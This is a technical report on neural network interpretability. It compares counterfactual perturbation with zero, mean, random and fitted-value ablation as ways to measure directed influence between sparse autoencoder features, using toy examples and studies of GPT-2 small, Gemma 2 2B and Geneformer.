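# Counterfactual perturbation and ablation as measures of functional connectivity between neural network features

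## Features, connections and the two ways to test them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how they affect one another. Much of this work now concerns features, which are quantities the network represents internally, such as whether the text mentions panic or names a place in the Baltic region. Once researchers have a list of features, they want to know which features affect which others, and how strongly.

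The usual way to test a connection between two features is to run the network, overwrite the earlier ("upstream") feature with a different value, and record what happens to the later ("downstream") one. Ablation inserts a value that carries no information about the current input, most simply zero. Counterfactual perturbation inserts the value the feature has on a different but comparable input. Both produce a number that looks like a connection strength, but the two numbers often differ in size and can differ in sign.

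### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector at each token position, typically made up of a thousand or more numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes this stream as the running sum of all layer outputs. Anything layer 2 adds is therefore available to both layer 3 and layer 20.

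A single neuron, which is one number in one of these vectors, is a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this property polysemanticity, describes it as a major challenge, and formally defines features as directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and a feature's value on a given input is the amount of that pattern present in the activations. A space of a thousand dimensions can contain far more than a thousand nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can represent more features than it has neurons as long as few features are active at once.

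To find the directions, researchers mostly train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from those values:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. For Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, Kendiukhov expanded 1,152 activations into 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time. Depending on the layer, the features accounted for 77 to 85% of the variance in the activations, leaving 15 to 23% in ε. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical framework for interpretability, that this error never reaches zero in practice.

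Another reason for caution is that the features in an SAE's dictionary depend on its training, whereas neurons are part of the network's architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats any graph of features as a hypothesis about the network's computation. The intervention experiments test that hypothesis.

### Why firing together is not enough

The easiest way to draw a feature graph is to run a lot of text through the model, without intervening on it, and link the features that are active together. Neuroscientists call this kind of link functional connectivity. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, whatever its cause, and effective connectivity as the influence that one system exerts over another. If A drives B and B drives C, then all three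 correlate. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* points out that, for this reason, a map of correlations is generally much denser than a map of influences.

Interpretability researchers have not kept the terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" distinct. Kendiukhov uses "functional connectivity" in the correlational sense, for Geneformer features in different layers that fire together more often than chance. This report is about directed influence, which a neuroscientist would call effective connectivity. From here on, "functional connectivity" means how much a downstream feature changes when an experimenter changes an upstream feature's value.

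In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for links between features in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, without intervening on it. With 24,576 features per layer, they had about 300,000 features and 6 billion possible links between adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and scored every pair on four measures, including correlation and the share of a downstream feature's firings on which the upstream feature also fired. In the resulting graph, one chain of features concerned with panic or fear runs through six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. A layer-2 feature for Estonia fires almost only when two layer-1 features both fire, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia, which looks like a logical AND.

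Features that fire together need not be causally connected. The word "Estonia" leaves many traces in the residual stream, and the layer-2 feature could depend on one trace while the Baltic feature depends on another. Both would then fire on every mention of Estonia, but deleting the Baltic feature would not affect the layer-2 feature. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features could in principle fire through unrelated mechanisms, so they sampled pairs across the whole range of similarity scores, set the upstream feature to zero, and measured the change downstream. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relation was weak, and the team concluded that readers should treat the graph as primarily correlational. The test recorded only the absolute size of the change, so it could not show whether the upstream feature strengthened or suppressed the downstream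 one. It would also have missed any influence that a second, redundant upstream feature could replace.

Later co-activation work has added interventions, though not always on the links between features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built graphs for single prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and linked two features in adjacent layers when their correlation across the prompt's tokens exceeded 0.9. They then zeroed whole clusters of linked features. When they zeroed the "China" cluster, "Beijing" was no longer the top answer to a prompt about China's capital, and the capitals of other countries took its place. On translation prompts, only two or three clusters had a marked effect. These experiments provide decent causal evidence about how clusters affect the model's output, but no evidence about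 any single link inside a cluster, because the researchers never changed one feature and measured its neighbour.

A 2026 comparison with ablation overstates the support for co-activation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, zeroed 120 Geneformer features one at a time and listed the downstream features that changed. Between 91 and 95% of those also appeared as targets in the earlier co-activation graph, and Kendiukhov takes this to validate both methods. But in the three downstream layers compared, that graph already reached 4,101, 4,369 and 4,205 of the 4,608 features (89, 95 and 91%), so randomly chosen features would have overlapped about as well. The two graphs also had no upstream features in common, so the comparison could not match any individual link with its counterpart.

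Co-activation is a reasonable way to shortlist pairs. To find out whether one feature influences another, someone has to change it.

### The edit and the score

Ablation and counterfactual perturbation share one operation. Take the activations h, find the feature's current value fᵢ, and replace it with a chosen value v:

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

The intervention is zero ablation when v = 0 and counterfactual perturbation when v comes from another input. The network then continues from h′ as usual, and the experimenter measures the downstream feature.

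The rule follows from the SAE equation above. For the zero version, Balcells and colleagues encoded the activations, set one feature value to zero, decoded the altered list, and added back the reconstruction error ε from the untouched run. Every term except fᵢdᵢ cancels, so this is the same as subtracting fᵢdᵢ from h. Deng and colleagues instead replaced the activations with the decoder's output, without adding back ε, so their edited state differs from the original by the reconstruction error as well as the intended change. The same arithmetic applies to whole components. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, the patched input to a later layer is the old input, minus one earlier layer's output, plus that layer's output on another prompt.

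Write g(h) for the value of the downstream feature when the network continues from h. The influence score is its original value minus its value after the edit, averaged over inputs:

score = average of [g(h) − g(h′)]

A positive score means that the downstream feature was higher with the original value than with v, so the original value raised it. A negative score means that the original value lowered it. Papers differ on this sign convention and its terminology. In his circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov calls 80% of the links in the main Geneformer experiment "inhibitory", meaning that zeroing the upstream feature lowered the downstream one. Those links have positive scores under the definition above, and most people would call them excitatory.

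A large edit usually has a larger downstream effect than a small one, so it helps to divide each input's difference by fᵢ − v. This gives a slope, the downstream change per unit of upstream change. The slope is undefined when v equals fᵢ, so those inputs are excluded. Slopes make edits of different sizes comparable, but those edits can still give different slopes, because the response may be nonlinear between fᵢ and v.

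The score covers every route from the upstream feature to the downstream one, including routes through other features, so in the A–B–C chain, editing A changes C. Isolating a single route requires path patching, a more elaborate procedure that Geiger and colleagues describe as inserting new values at the sender while freezing chosen variables at their original values. The score is also an average, so it can hide variation between contexts. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many different contexts and examined how the model's output scores changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. They measured effects on outputs rather than on downstream features, but the spread of the connectivity score is worth checking for the same reason before relying on its mean.

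### A toy network in which the sign flips

The two choices of v can give opposite answers even in a network small enough to solve by hand. Let the upstream feature a equal 2 on half of all natural inputs and 4 on the other half. Let the downstream feature be

d = ReLU(a − 1) + 5·ReLU(1 − a)

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. There are two units here. The first is active when a is above 1, and the second when a is below 1. On natural inputs a is never below 1, so the second unit never does anything, and d is 3 when a is 4 and 1 when a is 2. At a = 0 the first unit goes quiet and the second produces 5.

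| Original a | Inserted value | d before | d after | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 (other input) | 3 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 (zero ablation) | 3 | 5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 (other input) | 1 | 3 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 5 | −4 | −2 |

On the input where a is 4, replacing 4 with 2 lowers d by 2, so a appears to support d. Zeroing a instead raises d by 2, so a appears to suppress d. Both calculations are correct, and the network does produce d = 5 when a is 0. But a is never 0 unless an experimenter sets it to 0, and the second unit, which causes the whole reversal, is inactive on every natural input. Such a unit is a hidden pathway. Finding out whether trained networks contain many of them requires experiments on those networks, not this toy example.

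The table also shows why the slope is worth computing. Swapping the two inputs' values in both directions gives raw scores of +2 and −2, which average to zero, as if a had no influence. The slope is +1 in both directions. An experimenter who reports raw scores instead has to fix the direction of the swap.

Ablation can agree with the swap if the experimenter chooses a different replacement value. Replacing a with its mean, 3, makes d equal 2 and gives a slope of +1 from either input, as the swap does, even though no natural input has a = 3. Zero ablation gives a different result because zero lies on the other side of the bend at a = 1. The swap covers only the range between a = 2 and a = 4, so it doesn't show what would happen at a = 10. If an engineer plans to delete the feature from a working model, the zero-ablation result is the relevant one, since d will rise.

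Co-activation gives the correct sign here, because a and d are perfectly correlated on natural inputs. But a feature c that always equals half of a and feeds into nothing would also be perfectly correlated with d, even though every edit to c would give a score of zero.

### Whether a feature matters, and how

Geiger and colleagues give a more abstract account of what ablation can establish. They compare a network with a simpler causal model of it, and ask whether interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. For an ablation study, the simpler model needs three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the ablation has taken place. The output is the network's normal output when the switch is off, and the degraded behaviour the experimenter expected from losing the concept when it is on. No variable in this model stands for the concept itself or the values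 it can take. They conclude that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it.

Counterfactual perturbation is one of a family of methods called interchange interventions, in which an internal variable is given the value it would have had on another input. With these methods, the simpler model can include a variable for the concept, with its own values, and the experimenter can compare what the two models do when that variable changes. In the toy example, ablation produces the same state whatever a was before (switch on, d = 5). The swap produces two values of a, each with its own value of d, which begins to show how d depends on a.

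The toy example suggests that the division may overrate ablation, because zero ablation can miss an influence that operates on natural inputs and can report one that does not. If the weight on the second unit is 3 instead of 5, zeroing a when it is 4 leaves d at exactly 3, so the score is zero even though a plainly matters. If the weight stays at 5 but the first unit is deleted, d is 0 on every natural input regardless of a, yet zeroing a still produces a score of −5. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for ablations that edit a network's weights, showing that the effect of such an ablation and the effect of inserting a value from another input depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

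### What people call these operations

The literature is harder to read because papers use the same terms for different experiments. "Activation patching" is the broadest term. It means overwriting an internal activation during a run, most often with a value recorded on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) counts zero and mean ablation as kinds of patching, but Geiger and colleagues would reserve the term for interchange interventions.

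When the inserted value comes from another input, it matters which run receives it. Noising inserts a value from the altered input into a run on the original input, and denoising inserts a value from the original input into a run on the altered one. In the toy example, if the original input is a = 4, swapping 4 for 2 is noising and swapping 2 for 4 is denoising.

"Resample ablation" is the least consistently used term. In some papers it means replacing an activation with a randomly drawn one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads (components that move information between token positions) and draws the replacement uniformly from a pool of prompts and positions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses an independently sampled input and lists "counterfactual ablation" as a separate method. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studies whole layers and takes its replacements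 from 15 alternative prompts in the dataset.

Elsewhere the same phrase means a deliberately matched value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) that value is the component's activation on the counterfactual paired with the current input, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* treats the phrase as another name for noising. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says only that the value comes from "some other corrupted input", which fits either meaning. Geiger and colleagues trace a third sense to a method called causal scrubbing, in which the other input is random except that it must agree with the current one on some variable the researcher thinks the component represents. This is nearly the opposite of a counterfactual swap, in which the two inputs differ in exactly the respect under study.

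The term "counterfactual ablation" can also mislead. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the alternative input. This is counterfactual perturbation, though "ablation" suggests removal. The inserted value carries information that points towards a wrong answer.

The source of the replacement value v is a better guide to the type of experiment than the experiment's name. An experiment is an ablation if v carries no information about the current input, whether v is zero, a mean, a random draw or a fitted constant. It is a counterfactual perturbation if v comes from a comparable input chosen because it differs from the current one in a known way, even when researchers call the experiment resampling.

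## Removing a feature: zero, mean, random and fitted values

Ablating a feature means replacing its value rather than deleting it, because the later layers still require some value as input. The experimenter has to choose the replacement, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

A circuit's measured performance can depend heavily on the values that replace ablated connections. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal connections that can carry out a task while the experimenter ablates all the others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing the ablated connections' values with values from altered prompts. When mean values were used instead, the circuits for completing a computer function's documentation scored 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third.

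*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding that depends on the inserted value. With values resampled from other inputs, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were derived from, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, reversing in two models, and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The mean-ablation result is more informative, because zeroing connections left the larger models with at most 0.5% accuracy and so little room for an advantage.

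### Four values to insert

Zero ablation needs no data, and it suits an engineer who plans to delete the feature. It is harder to defend as a measure of influence on normal inputs because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The choice of token positions also matters. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson zero a component at every position except the first, which holds a padding token whose activations are the same for every prompt. Attention heads may read from that position when nothing else in the text is relevant, so zeroing it would damage the network without removing any information about the input.

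Mean ablation replaces a feature's value with its average over a reference set of inputs. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position, but pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Without pooling, if one prompt were longer than all the others, the average at its last position would be that prompt's own value, which identifies the input. The mean is the constant that gives the least squared error when the rest of the network responds linearly to the feature, but it can be arbitrarily bad when the response is strongly nonlinear.

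The mean can also be a value that the network rarely or never produces. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), plotted the distributions of individual attention neurons' values in the language model RoBERTa. Most had a single peak at zero, but a minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron can fall in the gap between the peaks, so they proposed peak ablation, which inserts the neuron's most common value. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. But with 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, zeros (11.2%) did better than means (10.5%) and peak values (6.4%).

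Random-draw ablation replaces a feature's value with the value it takes on an independently chosen input. It measures how much the network depends on the feature having the current input's value. Every inserted value is one the feature actually takes, but it also carries specific information about the wrong input. In the Mistral experiment, random draws left accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0%, far below the accuracy with any of the three constants. Some of that damage probably arose because Pochinkov and colleagues drew the values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text instead of ordinary prompts.

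Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, replaces a component's value with a fitted constant. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the ablated network's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones. The result estimates how well the network could perform a task without any information from that component. Each combination of component and task needs a separate fit.

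### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson motivate their method by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by information the inserted value carries. That value may fit a different input, so that the network responds as it would to that other input. It may also contradict what the rest of the network has computed, which produces a state that never arose in training and that the network was therefore never trained to respond to sensibly.

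Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which one component entirely determines the answer. The classifier gives label 1 a probability of 1 on the first input, and label 2 a probability of 1 on the second. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), would then be log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the component's value on the first input with its value from the second gives the correct label a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Both cases remove the same information, so the whole difference in loss comes from spoofing, the misleading information that the inserted value adds.

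In that second case, the inserted value and the resulting output both occur naturally, so spoofing can occur even when the network stays inside its normal operating range. Moving the network outside that range does not always cause spoofing, because later layers may process an unusual value exactly as they process the original.

The formal definition follows from this distinction. Write M(x) for the network's normal predictions on input x, and M(x; a) for its predictions when the component has the value a. The loss from inserting the constant a is

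L(a) = average over inputs x of the distance from M(x; a) to M(x)

where the distance is the KL divergence. Optimal ablation uses the constant a\* that makes L(a) smallest.

Li and Janson prove that no method whose inserted value is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than inserting the constant a\*, which minimizes L(a). Suppose a method draws a random value A independently of the input. When A equals a, the inputs still follow their usual distribution, so the expected loss is L(a). The method's overall loss is the average of L(A) over all draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, L(a\*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw gives the same value.

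The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. A counterfactual value depends on the current input, so the expected loss for a given value a is no longer L(a). In the extreme case, inserting the feature's original value gives a loss of zero.

Because all these methods remove all of the component's information about the input, any loss above the optimal loss must come from spoofing. But the optimal loss can also include spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong and exact information, every possible value may point to some particular input, so no constant would be neutral between inputs.

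### The four methods on the toy network

In the toy network, the upstream feature a is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the downstream feature d is correspondingly 1 or 3. Zeroing a switches on a hidden pathway that makes d equal to 5. We can repeat the comparison in this network using the mean squared error in d as the loss.

| Inserted value | d after the edit | Mean squared error when a was 2 | Mean squared error when a was 4 | Overall loss |
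|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Random draw (2 or 4) | 1 or 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean (3) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest possible loss is 1, which is the variance of d. Li and Janson would attribute 9 of the 10 units of loss under zero ablation to spoofing, and half of the loss under the random draw. The mean gives the same loss as the fitted constant because the network is linear between 2 and 4.

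But the fitted constant isn't unique. Setting a to 0.6 turns off the first unit and makes the second produce 5 × 0.4 = 2, so d is again 2 and the loss is again 1. Gradient descent that starts at the mean, 3, stays there. If it starts at zero and takes small steps, it stops at 0.6, which is outside a's natural range and where the hidden pathway produces all of d.

The two constants give very different measures of functional connectivity. The mean gives the natural slope of +1 on both inputs. The fitted value, a = 0.6, gives a slope of about +0.29 on the input where a was 4 and −0.71 on the input where a was 2. An experimenter who reports only the loss would miss this difference, so the fitted value needs reporting too, along with the feature's range on natural inputs.

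Raw scores cancel out here, as they did for the swap, and a loss has no sign to show the direction of a feature's effect. Optimal ablation was designed to measure how much a component matters, so finding the direction also requires computing slopes.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely to be common on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant, redundant mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. This argument is reasonable for spare copies of a mechanism, but weaker for the toy network's second unit, which is not a backup for anything. The weights happen to produce its output at a = 0.6, a value that never occurred in training, and in a real network the same unit could be useful on other inputs.

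### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson's main test of single components used the indirect-object task. Each prompt names two people, one of whom gives something away, and GPT-2 small has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated whole components rather than learned features, removing 156 one at a time: 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately). For the counterfactual comparison, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names.

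| Method | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random draw | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For at least half of the components, then, almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation loss was spoofing. The rank correlations suggest that zeroing inflates some components' losses by a larger factor than others', and so changes their order of importance. Zero ablation's ranking agrees only moderately with the counterfactual one (0.590), whereas optimal ablation's agrees closely (0.907). Li and Janson count that close agreement in favour of optimal ablation, because they consider well-matched counterfactuals the best of the earlier ways to isolate the effect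 of deletion. It is decent evidence, but the two methods could also agree because they share some of the same faults.

For the median component, the optimal loss is 89% of the counterfactual loss, but the average optimal loss is only 12% of the average counterfactual loss. A minority of components must account for most of the gap, presumably the ones that handle the names. Inserting such a component's value from a prompt about other people removes the right names and also supplies wrong ones. The effect of the wrong names distorts an estimate of how much the model relies on the component's information, but it should be included when measuring how the component's value affects downstream computation.

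Li and Janson also compared methods on whole circuits. They divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for the best circuit of 1,000 under each method. Filling the ablated connections with fitted constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual values did, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than random draws. Random draws did poorly partly because the indirect-object prompts follow several sentence templates, so a value recorded at one word is often inserted at an unrelated one. The loss from random draws was relatively low in a second task, completing a range of years, where every prompt follows the same template.

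### When zero is a normal value

Attention heads and MLP blocks produce some output on nearly every token, so zero is usually an abnormal value for them. Most SAE features, however, are zero most of the time. The average feature in Geneformer's autoencoders is active at only 0.7% of positions.

The choice of ablation method matters much less for a feature that is rarely active than for attention heads, because mean, random and fitted-value ablation are nearly the same as zero ablation. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, with an average value of 5 when it is. Its mean over all inputs is 0.05, and a random draw gives zero 99% of the time. A constant fitted on all inputs will usually be near zero too, since any other value would disturb the 99% of inputs on which the feature is off.

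The choice between zero and the mean matters again if the experimenter averages only over inputs on which the feature is active. The mean is then 5, and inserting it leaves the feature switched on at a typical strength. This tests whether the feature's exact strength matters, while zeroing tests whether its presence matters. If a report describes "mean ablation" without giving the reference set, readers can't tell which of the two was tested.

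Setting a feature to a common value can still produce an unusual combination of activations. For example, the layer-1 Baltic feature in GPT-2 small fires on mentions of Estonia and is zero on most text. Zeroing it on a sentence about Estonia leaves the other traces of "Estonia" in place, and the model may never have processed a text with all of those traces and no sign of the Baltic. This would be spoofing by contradiction. Zeroing a feature that marks text inside quotation marks would probably be safer, because the same words often appear both with and without quotation marks.

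Li and Janson doubt that anyone can avoid unusual combinations altogether. They note that a neuron's value is usually almost determined by the values of the others in its layer, so nearly any change to it alone produces a combination with practically no chance of occurring. Rejecting experiments for this reason would leave hardly any interventions. In their view, the important question is whether the later layers respond to the mismatch, which can't be determined from the size of the edit.

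Researchers could also train a network to handle zeros. Dropout sets random activations to zero at each training step, so later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a network. They don't recommend retraining a network for this purpose, because that produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each component look less important and the network harder to interpret.

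### One removal, many effects

Even where zero is a sensible value, removing a feature may not have the same effect each time. Hoang and Chatterjee found few features with a consistent effect on the output. They studied Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features and attached to the residual stream after layer 12. Removing a feature in one context gives a vector of changes in the scores for possible next tokens. If the feature always pushed the output the same way, the vectors from different contexts would lie along a single line.

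Hoang and Chatterjee subtract the same vector as Balcells and colleagues, but from a different baseline, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. They compare a run using the full reconstruction with a run using the reconstruction without the feature. Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so it cannot show up as part of the feature's effect. But neither run starts from the model's actual activations, and the later, nonlinear layers may respond differently to the reconstruction.

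They sorted features into two groups. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few dimensions, though usually more than one, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. This scatter is to be expected, because removing a copying feature makes "apple" less likely when the answer is "apple" and "ring" less likely when the answer is "ring". The effect vectors therefore have little in common, even though the feature performs the same operation each time.

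The same difficulty probably affects functional connectivity. A copying feature could strongly affect a different downstream feature in each context, so its average score for each one would be small. Averaging the absolute change, or scoring groups of similar contexts separately, would reveal influence that is lost in the signed mean.

### Two maps made by zeroing

Kendiukhov made the two largest maps of feature-to-feature influence described here by zeroing features in Geneformer. The first, from the circuit-tracing study, used 120 source features, all with clear biological annotations. For the second, Kendiukhov zeroed every layer-5 feature that was active often enough to test (*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, 2026).

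| | Map of selected features | Map of layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source features | 120 (30 each from layers 0, 5, 11 and 15) | 4,065 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Downstream layers measured | All later layers | 6, 11 and 17 |
| Rule for counting an edge | Effect size above 0.5 in absolute value, same sign in over 70% of cells | Same |
| Edges reported | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Control with a different inserted value | None described | None described |

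An "edge" here is a pair of features that passes both thresholds. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average change in the downstream feature divided by a standard deviation. Kendiukhov calls the divisor a pooled standard deviation, but he describes computing a running mean and variance of the changes themselves for the first map. If the divisor is the standard deviation of those changes, a tiny change that recurs in almost every cell will pass as easily as a large one, and the number of edges is a poor measure of their strength.

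The headline comparison between the maps is questionable. The layer-5 study describes its result as a 27-fold expansion over 52,116 edges traced from 30 features, but the earlier paper attributes those edges to 120 features in four layers. The earlier total is also unclear. The earlier paper's counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872, and layer 0 alone has 73,769, more than the reported total, but the paper does not explain the difference.

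Twenty cells is also a small sample for a search of about 56 million pairs, of which 2.5% count as edges. If the divisor is the spread of the changes, and those changes follow a bell curve, a pair with no average effect in the wider population of cells still has about a 4% chance of an effect size above 0.5 in a sample of 20. The consistency rule removes some chance results, and pairs in which nothing changes cannot produce them, but many individual edges could still be due to chance.

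The overall density looks more trustworthy than the individual edges. In the 200-cell study, where chance would almost never produce an effect of that size, layer-5 features averaged 191 edges into layer 6 and 62 into layer 17. In the 20-cell map, the averages are 171 and 63. The source features differ, so this isn't a replication, but such similar averages would be unlikely if most of the edges in the 20-cell map were noise.

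Sampling more cells would not settle what the edges mean. Between 65% and 89% of the edges in the four versions of the first experiment were what Kendiukhov calls "inhibitory", which would ordinarily be called excitatory. He takes this to show that features mostly carry information that later features need. Some of this result has a simpler explanation. A vector subtracted from the residual stream at layer 5 is still missing at layer 10 unless something in between restores it. A layer-10 feature with a similar direction will then have a lower activation even if no intervening layer has used the layer-5 feature. The first map includes links of this kind, such as one from a DNA-metabolism feature at layer 5 to another at layer 10.

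The minority of edges with the opposite sign are ambiguous too. Kendiukhov attributes them to features that the source normally suppresses, but they could also come from the autoencoders used to measure the downstream features, which keep only the 32 largest values at each position and set the rest to zero. When an ablation pushes one feature out of the top 32, another takes its place and appears to rise from zero, even if its underlying value has not changed. Comparing the values before the cut-off is applied would distinguish this effect from a real release from suppression.

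Neither paper describes recomputing the edges with the source feature set to a mean, a random draw or its value in another cell. Since these features are usually off, the first two would mostly have inserted values close to zero. The useful control would be to swap the source feature's value between cells where it is active at different strengths, then check whether the same targets respond in the same direction. The full layer-5 map took 17.7 hours on a laptop, so running this control on a few hundred source features would not have taken much computing time.

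## Replacing a feature with its value on another input

Counterfactual perturbation takes its replacement value from a second input, so most of the effort goes into choosing that input and aligning it with the first. For example, a competent model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" and "The key near the cabinet" with "is". An SAE on an early layer might have a feature that fires on plural nouns, and an SAE on a later layer might have one that fires when a plural verb should come next. We want to measure how strongly the plural-noun feature drives the plural-verb feature.

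The feature values for this pair are illustrative, not measured, but the task comes from published research. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used similar pairs, including one built on "The secretaries near the cars", to trace features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. *RelP* (2025) later used the same task to test a different way of estimating feature circuits.

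### The procedure on one pair

The two inputs should differ only in the property under study. "Keys" and "key" differ only in number. If the second sentence were "The lamp near the cabinet", the object would change too, and a downstream change could come from either difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version locates the parts that handle the language. The swap cannot reveal the effect of anything the two inputs share. For example, swapping between "keys" and "key" cannot reveal a feature that marks the start of "near the cabinet", even if the plural-verb feature depends on it.

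Researchers can also choose the second input so that they can predict the direction of the effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied prompts that the model should complete with a later year than the one given, and took replacement values from prompts whose year ended in 01. With its value replaced, a component that normally favours years after the given one will favour years after 01, which should increase the model's error.

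The tokens in the two sentences also have to line up. Both sentences have five tokens if the tokenizer keeps "keys" whole. If it splits the word into "key" and "s", every later word shifts by one position, and copying position by position would put the value recorded on "s" onto "near". Wessel (2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*) avoided this problem by using only single-token words and checking that every prompt had the expected length.

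The experimenter then runs the donor, the input that supplies the value, and records the plural-noun feature at the noun. The value might be 6 on "keys" and 0 on "key". To insert it, the experimenter runs the other sentence up to the same layer, makes the edit defined earlier at the noun's position, and runs the remaining layers. The reconstruction error ε keeps its value from the receiving run. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, so they treated it as a separate component that they could swap like a feature.

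The choice of layer matters because the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so it has to carry the subject's number from the noun to that position. In later layers, after it has done so, swapping the plural-noun feature's value at the noun has no effect on the verb, even if the feature is still active.

Finally, the experimenter reads the plural-verb feature at "cabinet". Marks and colleagues scored effects on the model's output, using the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) adapted their code to score effects on a later SAE feature, as functional connectivity requires. Marks and colleagues subtracted the original value from the edited one, so their scores have the opposite sign to the score defined earlier.

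To put numbers on the example, let p be the plural-noun feature and r be all the other signs of a plural subject. Before its activation threshold, the plural-verb feature is

V = p/2 + r/2 − 1

and the threshold turns negative values into zero.

| Run | p | r | V before the threshold | V after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys…", untouched | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "The key…", untouched | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
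| "The keys…" with p from "key" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "The key…" with p from "keys" | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the swap lowers V from 4 to 1, so the score is +3 and the slope is +0.5. Because the donor value is 0, this edit is identical to zero ablation, as often happens with SAE features. The edit in the fourth row has no counterpart in ablation, because it switches the feature on in a sentence where it is normally off.

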